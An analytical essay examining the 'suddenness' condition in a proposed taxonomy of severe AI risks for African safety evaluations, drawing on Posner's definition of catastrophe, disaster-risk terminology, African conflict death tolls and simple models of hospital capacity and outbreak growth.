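# Suddenness as a criterion for severe harm

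## What the criterion says and where it comes from

Under the suddenness criterion, a harm counts as severe only if it is large and happens fast enough to overwhelm ordinary coping and governance capacity. Coping capacity is the ability of people, services and organisations to manage a harmful event with the resources they have. Governance capacity is the ability of public institutions to detect problems, coordinate, and make and enforce decisions. Related ideas appear in disaster planning, European Union rules and AI companies' safety policies, though many definitions of severe harm use only a threshold for deaths, injuries or financial losses, without considering time.

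Two harms could each kill 3,000 people, one within a week, at more than 400 deaths a day, and the other over ten years, at fewer than one a day. Both exceed a cut-off of 2,000 deaths. But in the first case hospitals and ministries face everything at once, while in the second a health ministry has years in which it might notice the pattern and remove the cause. The word "severe" applies equally to both harms if it measures loss, but it may apply only to the first if it labels events that need special preparation. Using it as such a label does not imply that the people who die over the decade matter less.

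*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, February 2026) contains the clearest statement of the criterion for AI. Its lead authors work at the ILINA Program, an AI safety research group.

### A taxonomy for choosing what to test

Developers and outside researchers run safety evaluations to find dangerous failures in an AI system, ideally before release. Researchers design and validate most of these tests in Western settings, and Ireri and colleagues doubt that the results carry over. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and the region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization considers 4.45 necessary for universal coverage. A model can pass every test in a well-staffed clinic and still cause harm where nobody has time to check its advice. In January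 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Segun, Adams and colleagues had already argued in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) that AI risks in Africa may be more severe than elsewhere because of existing vulnerabilities and scarce resources.

Evaluators cannot test every combination of model, language, user and setting, and Ireri and colleagues estimate that the hardware to run a large open model costs between $40,000 and $300,000 or more, even second-hand. Evaluators therefore need a way to decide which risks to test for first. To help with this, Ireri and colleagues propose a taxonomy that reserves the label "severe AI risk" for a small class of cases that deserve scarce testing effort. They introduced the suddenness criterion as a filter for a research agenda,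 not as a general account of how bad a harm is.

They also preferred a procedure to a fixed list. A researcher starts from a harm that has already happened somewhere, maps how it came about, looks for the point at which a frontier AI system (one of the most capable general-purpose models) could enlarge it, and builds a threat model and a test around that point. *AfriGuard* (2026), a later African project on safety and refusals in African languages, instead uses a fixed list of ten safety categories, drawn partly from AI companies' policies and partly from meetings with two experts on AI ethics and governance in Africa. Such categories suit a system that must recognise the topic of a request, but they don't specify how many people a harm must affect, or how quickly, before it counts as severe.

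Ireri and colleagues begin their taxonomy with outcomes, which are the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic loss equal to 5% of a country's GDP. They then describe each pathway that could lead to such an outcome in terms of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. A hazard is the source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness in a system that lets the danger do damage, and exposure is the people and systems within the danger's reach.

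The paper's worked example is malaria. From 1955 the World Health Organization led a global eradication campaign that relied on sustained spraying and adapted its methods very little from place to place. It succeeded in many regions and failed in Africa. The hazard, the disease itself, was the same everywhere. The vulnerability was that African public health systems were weak and had to keep treating existing cases while the money went to eradication. The exposure was that malaria affected very large areas without robust health services. The planners had concentrated on the hazard, but the harm came from all three together. The paper predicts that evaluators will make the same mistake with AI if they study only the model. A model that writes incitement to violence is a hazard in any country. It is far more dangerous where group tensions are high and there is little fact-checking. Radio, text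 messages and word of mouth can also carry the material to people who have never been online.

Neither the pathways nor the short definition of critical harm that the authors recommend to evaluators includes a time limit, although their discussion of casualties ties the numbers to periods of weeks and months. Two further conditions, amplification and suddenness, narrow what qualifies, and suddenness makes time an explicit requirement.

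### Amplification and the but-for test

The term "amplification" comes from work on global catastrophic risk, where it means a mechanism that makes a hazard do more harm than its direct impact alone would. In the taxonomy, only frontier AI can be the amplifier. An evaluator has to show that the harm could cross the threshold only because of the presence or use of frontier AI.

This is a version of the but-for test from the law of liability. Under that test, a defendant's act did not cause an injury if the injury would have happened without it. Ireri and colleagues describe the test rather loosely, as whether a harm is more likely than not attributable to a significant factor. But they then apply a strict rule, under which a risk is a severe AI risk only if critical harm would not have occurred without the AI system.

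Let H₁ be the harm with AI, H₀ the harm that the same people and circumstances would have produced without it, and T the threshold. Amplification requires that H₁ ≥ T and H₀ < T. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines a different measure, "harmful capability uplift", as the incremental change in a user's capacity to cause harm when a frontier model assists. Uplift corresponds to the gap between H₁ and H₀, regardless of T, so an attack with a small uplift can meet the condition while one with a large uplift fails it. If T is 2,000 deaths, an attack that would have killed 1,900 people without AI and kills 2,100 with it meets the condition, although AI added only 200 deaths. An attack that goes from 5,000 deaths to 9,000 fails it, although AI added 4,000, because the attack would have crossed the threshold anyway.

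The causal bar is high so that resources go where the risk is greatest, but in the case of the second attack it directs them elsewhere. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, has a lower bar. It covers risks to which a developer's model would "materially contribute", which would probably include both attacks.

The but-for test is also hard to apply in practice, because an evaluator has to estimate H₀, which means knowing what an attacker could have done with a search engine, a textbook or an accomplice. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* says that current evaluations rarely measure what frontier models add beyond such conventional tools, and calls for experiments with human subjects to fill the gap. The taxonomy also can't handle a wholly new kind of harm, because amplification presupposes an existing danger. Ireri and colleagues acknowledge this and invite others to supply a procedure.

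### Suddenness and its debt to Posner

Suddenness concerns how fast a harm unfolds once it begins, not how soon it begins. Segun and colleagues divide the debate over AI safety into immediate and remote concerns, and harms of either kind can be sudden or slow.

Ireri and colleagues define suddenness in two ways. In their abstract, it covers harms that "materialise rapidly enough to overwhelm ordinary coping and governance capacity". In the body of the paper, it means harm whose onset seems discontinuous with preceding events. A harm can meet one definition without meeting the other. An airliner crashing into a city is discontinuous with what came before, but a well-equipped city can still manage the casualties. A cholera outbreak that returns every rainy season follows a familiar pattern, yet it may overwhelm the district hospital every time. The abstract's definition is more useful as a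 practical rule because it ties speed to the ability to respond, though the definition in the body has the longer history.

The phrase about discontinuity comes from *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) by Richard Posner, then a judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit. Posner defined a catastrophe as an event that people believe to be very improbable but that, if it happens, does damage "so great and sudden as to seem discontinuous" with everything before it. For this phrase, the paper twice cites *Catastrophic Risk* (2020), a survey by the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson of how philosophers and economists define catastrophe, and notes that Stefánsson is quoting Posner.

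The definition changed as others reused it. Posner's version combines low probability, great size and speed. Stefánsson quotes only the part about size and speed. Ireri and colleagues handle size separately, through their outcome thresholds, and describe harms that occur "so suddenly as to seem discontinuous" with what went before. Their taxonomy therefore relies on speed alone to create the sense of a break, which Posner attributed to size and speed together. It also leaves out low probability, which is sensible in a tool for choosing tests, since evaluators have good reason to look for likely harms too.

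The scale of harm is also much smaller than in Posner's book. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review of the book, reports that Posner was concerned with risks whose worst case could end advanced civilisation or worse. Posner concentrated on asteroid impacts, a runaway accident in a particle accelerator, climate change and bioterrorism, and set aside earthquakes, volcanoes and natural pandemics as too small. A harm that kills a few thousand people would have been far too small for him to include.

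Posner's judgement of climate change depended heavily on its speed. The projections of the time put warming by 2100 at between 1.4 and 5.8°C. Parson writes that Posner thought this too small to justify the cost of prevention if it came smoothly, a judgement that Parson disputed. Posner worried instead about abrupt change, such as the loss of continental ice sheets or a shutdown of the Atlantic circulation that keeps western Europe mild. The notice for a seminar he gave at Resources for the Future, an American research institute, likewise lists "abrupt, as distinct from gradual, global warming" among the neglected catastrophes (*Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, 2005). However, a review in The New York Review of Books quotes Posner using "catastrophe" more loosely, to mean "a momentous tragic usually sudden event", which makes suddenness typical of catastrophes but not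 required.

Stefánsson compares other available definitions using a case much like that of the week and the decade. A train accident at Kaprun in Austria killed 155 people, and the country treated it as a catastrophe. The question is whether 155 deaths in a hundred road accidents over four months would also be a catastrophe.

Under one definition, from the philosopher Martin Peterson, an outcome is catastrophic for a person or a society if its utility, a number for how desirable they consider it, is at or below some threshold n. Whether a set of deaths is catastrophic then depends on how one counts outcomes. If 155 more people died because the government raised the speed limit, their deaths look like one outcome, which may meet the threshold. If the deaths have no common cause, they look like many small outcomes, none of which meets it.

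Ralph Keeney's 1980 definition compares risks instead. If p is the probability of an event and k is the number of deaths it would cause, the risk (p, k) is more catastrophic than the risk (p′, k′) when pk = p′k′ and k > k′. In other words, both risks have the same expected number of deaths, but the more catastrophic one involves a less likely event that kills more people. Suppose that one person is certain to die on the roads each day, and that there is also a 1 in 155 chance each day of a train accident that kills 155 people. Both risks have an expected toll of one death a day, but the train risk is more catastrophic.

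Neither Peterson's definition nor Keeney's reliably separates 3,000 deaths in a week from 3,000 deaths over a decade. The but-for test already ties all the slow deaths to a single cause, so under Peterson's definition they could count as one outcome and meet the threshold as readily as the fast ones. Keeney's formula has no term for time, so it ranks two equally probable harms of 3,000 deaths the same. Posner's definition does separate them, because only the week of deaths breaks with what came before. A taxonomy meant to exclude slow harms therefore needed something like Posner's definition. The citation shows where the wording came from but adds little further support, since Stefánsson expressly declines to say which definition is the most useful or correct.

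### The two reasons for a time condition

Ireri and colleagues treat severity as a function of the concentration of harm, meaning the amount of harm per unit of time. They assume that slow harm "may be easier to manage and recover from" than rapid harm. They state this openly as an assumption and cite no evidence for it. The assumption is empirical, and it could turn out to be true of some harms and false of others.

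Their other reason for the time condition is that the methods for assessing long-term harms differ from those for short-horizon ones and lie outside the scope of their work. Without the condition, they write, some harms would meet the thresholds only over a very long period. Their example is 1,000 deaths over a decade, which they treat as meeting the threshold although it falls short of their own "thousands". They would call such a harm a societal impact of AI, even if it satisfied everything else in the taxonomy. The techniques they recommend support this distinction between methods to some extent. They suggest that forecasters look for precedents among events in which a latent danger suddenly grew and killed many people, and they list the difficulty of mapping gradual degradation as a major weakness of scenario planning, in which analysts prepare for several plausible futures.

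The two reasons support different conclusions. If slow harms are easier to manage, that is a reason to rank them below fast harms of the same size. If they only require different methods, then someone else should assess them, but how severe they are remains an open question.

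## What counts as sudden

Both reasons for a time condition assume that an evaluator can tell a sudden harm from a slow one. People call a harm sudden when it breaks with what came before, does its damage quickly, comes without warning, or does a great deal of damage in a short time. A plane crash fits all four meanings, so nobody has to choose between them. Other harms fit only some, so whether they count as severe depends on which meaning the evaluator uses.

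### Four properties and how to measure them

Discontinuity is the size of the break between a harmful event and the events before it. An evaluator can measure it by dividing the rate of harm during the event by the average rate over some earlier period. Stefánsson compares the 155 deaths at Kaprun with 552 deaths on Austrian roads in a year, or about 1.5 a day. On that baseline, the accident killed people at roughly a hundred times the ordinary rate. The ratio depends on the baseline, though, and would be much larger if the baseline were deaths on railways alone. Posner's phrase makes the measure even less definite, because a harm only has to "seem" discontinuous, which depends on what people knew beforehand.

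Onset time is the time a harmful event takes to do most of its damage, where "most" is a chosen share, such as 80%. If D(t) is the damage done by time t after the event starts, and D is the final total, then the onset time at 80% is the smallest t for which D(t) ≥ 0.8D. The choice of 80% is arbitrary, but in practice agreeing on a share is often easier than agreeing on when the event started.

Warning time is the time from a usable signal that harm is coming to the first damage. A signal is usable if it reaches someone who can act on it and is specific enough to justify acting. Warning time is negative when people learn of a harm only after it has begun.

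The concentration of harm, such as deaths per day, depends on the period over which an evaluator counts. If an event kills 1,000 people in ten days and nobody in the next ninety, its concentration is 100 deaths a day over the first ten days and 10 a day over the full hundred. The peak figure matters more to a hospital, because beds that were empty last month don't help it treat today's patients. High concentration doesn't require a break with the past, since a disease could kill 1,000 people every day for twenty years. Stefánsson uses "concentration" in another sense, for Keeney's comparison of risks.

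Official vocabularies tend to mix these properties. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) publishes standard terms for disaster planners, which the General Assembly adopted in 2017. UNDRR defines a sudden-onset disaster as one triggered by a hazard that "emerges quickly or unexpectedly", so either speed or lack of warning is enough. It lists epidemic disease as a slow-onset disaster, along with drought and sea-level rise, a label that fits the onset time of a typical epidemic. DesInventar, a database of disaster losses, instead defines disease as an "unusual, often sudden" increase in cases, or the arrival of an infection that is new to a region, which fits the discontinuity of an epidemic.

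### Irreversibility and duration

A harm is irreversible to the extent that nobody can restore what it destroyed at a reasonable cost. An evaluator could measure this as the share of the loss that remains after a stated period of repair. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a "flash crash" in May 2010 in which leading US stock indices fell, erasing almost $1 trillion in market value, and rebounded in less than half an hour. This was about as fast as an economic harm can be, but the market quickly recovered most of the loss. Deaths are irreversible however quickly they occur, so irreversibility can't distinguish 3,000 deaths in a week from 3,000 over a decade.

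Some irreversible harms have no fast phase. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* discusses "desired dystopias", in which a society settles permanently into a deeply flawed state that many of its members favour. Humanity would lose the chance of a better future without any spike in deaths or economic damage, and the people living through it might never notice a catastrophe. Several lists therefore treat speed and reversibility separately. Chin cites the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which has separate entries for high velocity and for harms that are difficult or impossible to reverse.

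Duration is how long the effects continue after the damage. UNDRR separates disaster damage, which occurs during and immediately after the event, from disaster impact, which is the total effect and may last a long time. Onset time applies to the damage and duration to the impact. Chin's example of a rapid loss of control is the 1973 coup in Chile, when the military overthrew an elected government on 11 September and ruled for 17 years. The length of military rule made the coup far more harmful, but it doesn't affect how sudden the coup was.

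Ireri and colleagues' main assumption, that slow harm may be easier to "manage and recover from", combines two claims. Whether people can manage a harm while it unfolds depends on its speed. But recovery depends at least as much on what the harm destroyed and who can pay to replace it, so people can recover more easily from some fast harms than from some slow ones.

### Four cases that pull the properties apart

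Suppose astronomers predict an asteroid strike on a populated region ten years ahead. As Stefánsson notes, scientists can calculate the probability of a collision with good confidence, so the prediction is a usable signal. The impact would do most of its damage within hours, at an enormous rate, and nothing in the region's history would resemble it. The strike is therefore sudden by discontinuity, onset time and concentration. It is far from sudden by warning time, because a government would have a decade to try to deflect the asteroid or move people away. If everyone left in time, the strike would destroy a great deal of property but kill almost nobody.

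An earthquake in a known seismic zone has an equally short onset time, but the warning is different. Geologists can say that a damaging earthquake is likely within some decades, but not in which week. That is enough warning to strengthen a school, but not to evacuate it. Warning time is therefore always relative to a particular action. Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, gives a similar case in the New Orleans flood of 2005. The US Army Corps of Engineers had put the annual probability of such a flood at 0.33%, which comes to almost 10% over thirty years. That figure could justify spending on flood defences, but residents couldn't use it to predict the year of the flood.

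The earthquake also shows that discontinuity is a weak test, because the result depends on the period used for comparison. It is a complete break from the previous year, when no building fell down, but it continues a familiar pattern of the previous five centuries, in which the same fault may have slipped several times.

An epidemic that spreads unnoticed for months gives almost the opposite result to the asteroid. Suppose it kills one person in the first week, and weekly deaths double until it ends after the twelfth week, for a total of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2,048 = 4,095 deaths. Suppose also that nobody recognises the outbreak until the end of the eighth week, when 255 people have died. Measured from the first death, the onset time is nearly twelve weeks and the warning time is about minus eight weeks. The remaining 3,840 deaths, 94% of the total, occur in the four weeks after discovery.

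Measured by onset time the epidemic is slow, but by warning time it is sudden. Its concentration is about 49 deaths a day over the twelve weeks and 293 a day in the last week. Whether it is discontinuous depends on the observer. An epidemiologist who later reconstructs the curve will find steady doubling with no break, while a doctor in the ninth week sees a ward that was quiet a month ago and is now full.

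The final example is a dam that decays for decades and fails in an hour. The decay hurts nobody, so the harmful event starts with the breach, and the onset time is short. The flood is also discontinuous and highly concentrated. The warning time could be anything from twenty years to nothing. Cracks are a usable signal if an inspector finds them and reports them to an owner with money for repairs, but not if nobody inspects the dam or reads the report. The warning time therefore depends on the institutions around the dam as much as on the concrete. Chin notes the same pattern in the flash crash, when the market collapsed within minutes but automated high-frequency trading had taken years to spread.

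| Case | Discontinuity | Onset time | Warning time | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid strike predicted ten years ahead | Sudden | Sudden (hours) | Not sudden (ten years) | Sudden |
| Earthquake in a known seismic zone | Depends on the length of the record | Sudden (minutes) | Sudden for evacuation, not for building | Sudden |
| Epidemic unnoticed for months | Depends on the observer | Not sudden (twelve weeks) | Sudden (no warning) | Sudden at its peak, much less so on average |
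| Dam that decays for decades | Sudden | Sudden (one hour) | Depends on inspection | Sudden |

### The readings that Ireri and colleagues use

Ireri and colleagues use all four properties, along with a fifth idea, overwhelming people's capacity to respond. They define suddenness by capacity in the paper's abstract and by discontinuity in the body, and they make severity depend on concentration. They refer to onset time when they describe the taxonomy as meant for harm at scale "within a relatively short period". They bring in warning time when discussing a method for tracing accidents to failures of control. Among the conditions that leave a place open to "sudden, catastrophic failures", they list a shortage of sensors, which may delay the detection of a biological or chemical release until casualties mount.

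An undetected biological release could follow the same course as the hidden epidemic. Ireri and colleagues call such a release a sudden failure because nobody sees it coming. If they measured onset time alone, they might have to exclude it, since months could pass between the first infection and most of the deaths. An evaluator who had read only their definition of suddenness would have to choose between the epidemiologist's view and the doctor's.

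They return to capacity when they suggest precedents for forecasters to study. One kind is mass violence in which inflammatory content spread "faster than institutions could respond". The abstract uses the same idea, which would be a workable test if they said how fast institutions can respond. They do advise evaluators to treat enforcement, regulatory coherence and coordination as variables when modeling threats in weak states, but they give no unit for capacity and no level at which a harm overwhelms it.

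Some of this mixture comes from combining definitions that Stefánsson presents as rivals. Under a threshold definition, the smallest possible improvement can mean that an event no longer counts as a catastrophe, while Posner's definition requires a real gap between catastrophes and ordinary events. Ireri and colleagues combine a casualty threshold with Posner's discontinuity and add deaths per unit of time. If a steadily worsening trend leads to a harm just over the threshold, that harm is large enough to qualify but does not meet the discontinuity requirement, even if it kills many people in a short time.

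### The casualty tiers and four African cases

Ireri and colleagues come closest to a numerical time limit in their discussion of casualties, where they adopt two tiers. In the main tier, critical harm is the death or grave injury of thousands of people over months. In the other, the death or grave injury of hundreds of people within weeks "equally qualifies". They make the slower tier the main one because they expect harms from AI to spread over months more often than they occur in single incidents. They offer no evidence for this expectation, and it is in tension with the suddenness criterion, which would count against many of those harms.

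The tiers are based on four episodes of violence, chosen as major human-caused catastrophes of roughly the past decade. For three of the four, the death rate is uncertain or depends on the period measured.

Eritrean soldiers massacred civilians in Axum, a town in Ethiopia's Tigray region, on 28 and 29 November 2020. Human Rights Watch estimated that they probably killed more than 200 people on those two days, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Eritrean troops killed hundreds, including children, in Ethiopia massacre* (2021). Jean-Baptiste Gallopin, co-author of a human rights report on the massacre, told VOA that the soldiers killed hundreds over "roughly 24 hours", which gives a rate of more than 200 deaths a day. But the violence began earlier. Human Rights Watch (2021) dates the indiscriminate shelling of the town to 19 November and reports that soldiers shot civilians for a week after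 they took it. Amnesty International's *Ethiopia* briefing covers 19 to 29 November. Averaged over those eleven days, 200 deaths is about 18 a day, though the true figure must be higher because the 200 excludes people who died before the 28th.

In Baga, a town in north-eastern Nigeria, the uncertainty is in the death toll. Fighters from the Islamist group Boko Haram attacked the town and nearby villages from 3 to 7 January 2015, and Ireri and colleagues give a range of 150 to 2,000 deaths over those five days, or 30 to 400 a day. The lower figure comes from the Nigerian military, which, according to Human Rights Watch (2015), was apparently trying to deflect criticism. Amnesty International points out that this figure also includes dead Boko Haram fighters, and thinks the real toll could be much higher. The higher figure is also uncertain. Human Rights Watch (2015) found that Boko Haram killed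 more than 1,000 civilians in all its attacks from the start of the year to late March. That count is a minimum based on witnesses and media reports, so it neither supports nor rules out 2,000 deaths at Baga. A resident told Human Rights Watch (2015) that no one had stayed behind to count bodies.

The other two cases are slower. Ireri and colleagues put the death toll of the crisis after Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election at 3,000 or more over five months, or about 20 deaths a day. They put the toll of Burundi's 2015 political crisis at 700 to 1,000 deaths within a year, or two to three a day.

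In the following table, "hundreds" means at least 200, "thousands" means at least 2,000, and "weeks" means at most three weeks. The last column applies the definition that Ireri and colleagues finally recommend to evaluators, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people, with no time limit.

| Case | Deaths | Period | Deaths per day | Thousands over months | Hundreds within weeks | Final definition |
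|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axum, 2020 | More than 200 | About one day | More than 200 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Baga, 2015 | 150 to 2,000 | Five days | 30 to 400 | Passes only at the top estimate | Passes if at least 200 died | Passes only at the top estimate |
| Côte d'Ivoire, 2010 | At least 3,000 | Five months | About 20 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Burundi, 2015 | 700 to 1,000 | One year | 2 to 3 | Fails | Fails at the average rate | Fails |

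Côte d'Ivoire passes both tiers because 20 deaths a day comes to about 420 in three weeks. Burundi passes neither at its average rate, which would produce fewer than 60 deaths in three weeks. A short, especially violent period within the year might reach 200, however. These figures count only deaths, while the thresholds also cover grave injuries, so counting those could change some results.

If "months" means six months and "weeks" means three weeks, Ireri and colleagues' two tiers require roughly the same minimum number of deaths per day. The first tier's 2,000 deaths over six months is about 11 a day, and the second tier's 200 deaths over three weeks is between 9 and 10 a day. Each tier also needs a minimum total, because otherwise a bus crash that killed a dozen people would qualify. By the military's figure, the deaths at Baga were fast enough to qualify, at 30 a day, but the total of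 150 was too low.

The final definition leaves out the faster tier, and the paper doesn't explain why. Ireri and colleagues may have wanted a shorter sentence, but the omission changes which cases qualify. Axum, where soldiers killed more than 200 people in about a day, doesn't qualify, while Côte d'Ivoire, where the death rate was about a tenth as high, does. The suddenness criterion can't correct this, because it can only remove harms that have already met the threshold for size. The paper also urges evaluators in conflict zones to test whether a model can write incitement that triggers sudden mass violence. Such violence could easily resemble the killings in Axum, and an evaluator who copied only the final definition would have grounds to ignore it. Evaluators who want the taxonomy to favour concentrated harm should keep both tiers.

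### The reading that fits the purpose

The criterion is meant to pick out harms that people must prepare for in advance, because they can't catch up once the harm has started. The capacity test in the abstract fits that purpose best, and an evaluator can make it measurable with three of the four properties. Warning time and onset time show how long institutions have to act before most of the damage is done. The evaluator can compare this with their response time, which is the time they need to detect a harm, decide what to do and put an effective response in place. Peak concentration shows how much load hospitals and other services would have to handle in the meantime. Discontinuity is useful mainly as a clue, since institutions often have no plans for an event unlike anything they remember.

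This reading classifies the four constructed cases more sensibly. The asteroid strike is sudden only for a government that can't move the population within ten years. The earthquake is sudden for rescue services, regardless of the fault's historical record. The epidemic is sudden if the authorities can't respond effectively in the four weeks after its discovery, even though the deaths began two months earlier. The dam's failure is sudden if nobody could have acted on the cracks.

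Under this reading, the same harm can count as sudden in one country and not in another. An outbreak that a district with a working laboratory would catch in its second week may go undetected for two months in a district without one. This variation suits a tool for deciding where to test, though it would be a defect in a scale that ranks harms by how bad they are.

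## How speed overwhelms the capacity to respond

A fast harm can defeat a response by producing more victims than hospitals and other services can handle at once, or by growing faster than anyone can organise to stop it. Ireri and colleagues' phrase "ordinary coping and governance capacity" covers the abilities that fail in each case.

### Coping capacity and governance capacity

UNDRR's *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction* (2017) limits coping capacity to what people, organisations and systems can manage "using available skills and resources". A field hospital that could arrive next month therefore adds nothing to today's capacity. The definition sets no time limit. One of the competing definitions collected on Fraunhofer's *Coping Capacity* page confines the term to overcoming adverse conditions "in the short to medium term", but it doesn't specify days or weeks. To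 use coping capacity in a test of speed, an evaluator has to restate it as a rate, such as patients treated per day.

Governance capacity, which belongs to public institutions, overlaps with coping capacity, since UNDRR counts institutions, leadership and management as part of capacity in general. The main difference is that coping capacity deals with damage that has already reached people, by treating the injured or sheltering the homeless, while governance capacity can change the course of the harm, for example by ordering an evacuation or closing a contaminated water supply.

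A country can have plenty of money and experience and still handle a disaster badly. *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a UNDRR report (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), gives the example of the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. Japan is rich and has long experience of earthquakes, but an independent investigation concluded that people had caused the disaster and that poor communication between regulators, the plant's operator and the government had made it worse.

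The suddenness criterion is stricter than UNDRR's definition of a disaster. UNDRR defines a disaster as a serious disruption of a community or society, at any scale, that leads to losses when a hazardous event interacts with exposure, vulnerability and capacity. The disruption doesn't have to exceed anyone's ability to cope; an annotation adds only that the effects "may test or exceed" that ability. If a river floods a town and the town's own crews rescue everyone and repair the damage, the flood is still a disaster by UNDRR's definition, but it hasn't overwhelmed the town.

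### Who responds, and when they fail

Disaster response has layers, and each takes over when the one below runs out of resources. Households respond first, relying on savings, stored food, relatives and neighbours. PreventionWeb, UNDRR's information-sharing site, warns against describing capacity as the opposite of vulnerability, because even poor and vulnerable people have some capacity. A harm overwhelms a household when its members can't meet an urgent need, such as water or medical treatment, with what they have.

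Clinics, fire crews and police form the next layer of response. A harm overwhelms them when they cannot give victims enough help in time. This corresponds roughly to what UNDRR calls a small-scale disaster, which affects only local communities but requires outside help.

A national government can send staff, money and equipment to the affected places and use legal powers that a town lacks. A harm overwhelms the government when reinforcements can't arrive in time, or when officials can't make and enforce the necessary decisions. UNDRR's term "large-scale disaster" covers any disaster that affects a society and requires national or international assistance, so it can apply whether or not the national government is overwhelmed.

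Foreign aid is the last layer of response, and it fails when it comes too late or when the same harm hits the donors. Stauffer and colleagues note that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, countries concentrated on their own responses and often imposed travel restrictions and lockdowns independently. If foreign aid fails too, no other source of help remains. This fits Stauffer and colleagues' definition of global catastrophic risks as events that could lead to disaster beyond the collective capability of governments and the private sector to control.

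Several levels of government can fail in the same event. Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, overwhelmed local, state and federal authorities in the United States and killed more than 1,200 people. Stauffer and colleagues attribute the poor response to inadequate preparation, poor communication and too few resources.

Speed matters because each hand-over from one level of response to the next takes time. Someone has to notice that local resources are running out, ask for help and wait for it to arrive. This can happen several times during a harm that unfolds over months, but when a harm unfolds in hours, most victims have to rely on what their household and the nearest clinic already have.

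An evaluator has to specify whether a harm must overwhelm a household, district services or the national government. If overwhelming a household were enough, almost any house fire would qualify. Ireri and colleagues are concerned with harms that cause thousands of casualties or a loss of 5% of GDP, which suggests that a harm must overwhelm at least district services, and usually the national government.

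### What the INFORM Risk Index measures

The best-known attempt to score coping capacity across countries is the INFORM Risk Index, which humanitarian agencies use to decide where crises are most likely to need outside help. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre leads the technical work. The index scores each country from 0 to 10 on hazard and exposure (H), vulnerability (V), and lack of coping capacity (C), with higher scores being worse. The overall risk score is the geometric mean of the three, (H × V × C)^(1/3).

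Lack of coping capacity has an institutional part and an infrastructure part. The institutional part covers the government's work to reduce disaster risk and the quality of governance, with indicators such as government effectiveness and perceived corruption. The infrastructure part covers communications, physical infrastructure and access to health care, with indicators such as access to electricity, mobile phone subscriptions, road density and doctors per person.

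For a test of speed, an evaluator should look only at the score for lack of coping capacity, not the overall risk score. A country that scores 8 for hazard, 4 for vulnerability and 2 for lack of coping capacity has an overall score of 4, the cube root of 8 × 4 × 2. A country that scores 2, 4 and 8 also gets a 4, although it has far less ability to respond.

The indicators in C, the coping capacity score, mostly describe what a country has, such as doctors and roads, and not how quickly anyone can put them to use. Two countries with the same number of doctors per head and equally effective governments by the usual measures might have nearly identical scores, even if one can open an emergency operations centre in two hours and the other needs two weeks. National averages also hide the difference between a capital with three hospitals and a district with none. Although C doesn't measure response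 time, the two are probably correlated, because phones, electricity and roads affect how fast a warning or an ambulance travels.

### When casualties exceed treatment places

Suppose, for illustration, that an event injures 1,000 people and that the hospitals within reach can treat 50 a day. If the injured arrive evenly over 10 days, 100 people come each day and the hospitals treat half of them, so 500 people are still untreated at the end of the tenth day. If the same 1,000 people arrive evenly over 100 days, ten come each day. The hospitals treat all of them on arrival and could treat 40 more each day.

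Suppose N casualties arrive over L days, and hospitals can treat c people each day. When the arrivals stop, N − cL people are still untreated, or zero if that is negative. Nobody is left untreated if L is at least N/c. If hospitals can treat 50 people a day, an event that injures 1,000 people over 20 days or more therefore leaves nobody untreated, even if 1,000 is well above a cut-off for severe harm.

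Some patients will die if they are still untreated on the tenth day, while others will only be uncomfortable. Suppose N patients arrive over L days, each can safely wait w days, and hospitals treat c patients a day in order of arrival, skipping anyone who has waited too long. The number who miss treatment is N − c(L + w), or zero if that is negative. With 1,000 patients over ten days and 50 treated a day, 500 miss treatment if they can't wait at all, 400 if they can wait two days, and none if they can wait ten. The same hospitals can therefore cope with 1,000 broken wrists in ten days but not with 1,000 cases of severe bleeding.

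Extra capacity helps only if it comes soon enough. Suppose a neighbouring region doubles the number of places to 100 from the start of the sixth day. The hospitals then treat 250 people in the first five days and 500 in the next five, leaving 250 untreated at the end of the tenth day instead of 500. If the same help comes on the eleventh day, 500 people will have gone untreated until then, and it can save only those who are still alive.

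The calculation supports Ireri and colleagues' assumption that slow harm is easier to manage, but only if the 50 places are free. If ordinary patients already fill 45 of them, the harm that injures ten people a day leaves five untreated every day. After 100 days, 500 people have gone untreated, the same number as in the fast case.

### When harm grows during the delay

In the second mechanism, the harm multiplies while institutions prepare to stop it. T is the total number of days they need to detect the harm, decide on a response and mobilise. If the harm starts at H₀ and doubles every D days until the response takes effect, it reaches H₀ × 2^(T/D) by then.

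Suppose an outbreak starts with 10 cases. Health officials need six days to detect it, six days to decide what to do and nine days to get staff and supplies in place, so the response time, T, is 21 days. If cases double every three days, they will double seven times before the response takes effect, reaching 1,280. If they double every 21 days, they will reach only 20. The following table shows the number of cases when the response takes effect for other values of T and the doubling time, D.

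| Doubling time | Response in 7 days | Response in 21 days | Response in 42 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 50 | 1,280 | 163,840 |
| 7 days | 20 | 80 | 640 |
| 21 days | 13 | 20 | 40 |

Increasing the response time from 21 to 42 days doubles the size of the slowest outbreak and makes the fastest 128 times as large. The result depends on the ratio of response time (T) to doubling time (D), so a slow institution facing a slow harm can do as well as a fast institution facing a fast one. The effect of a delay is the same at any stage of the response. If cases double every three days, a three-day delay doubles the number of cases, whether a minister hesitates or a laboratory takes longer to confirm the disease.

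Detection often depends on the size of the harm, because nobody notices an outbreak until enough people are ill. Suppose officials notice this one at 40 cases. If cases double every three days, they reach 40 in six days, as before. If they double every 21 days, they take 42 days. Officials then need another 15 days to decide and mobilise, by which time the slow outbreak has reached about 66 cases, rather than the earlier 20. It goes unnoticed for much longer than the fast outbreak, but is about a twentieth of the size when the response begins.

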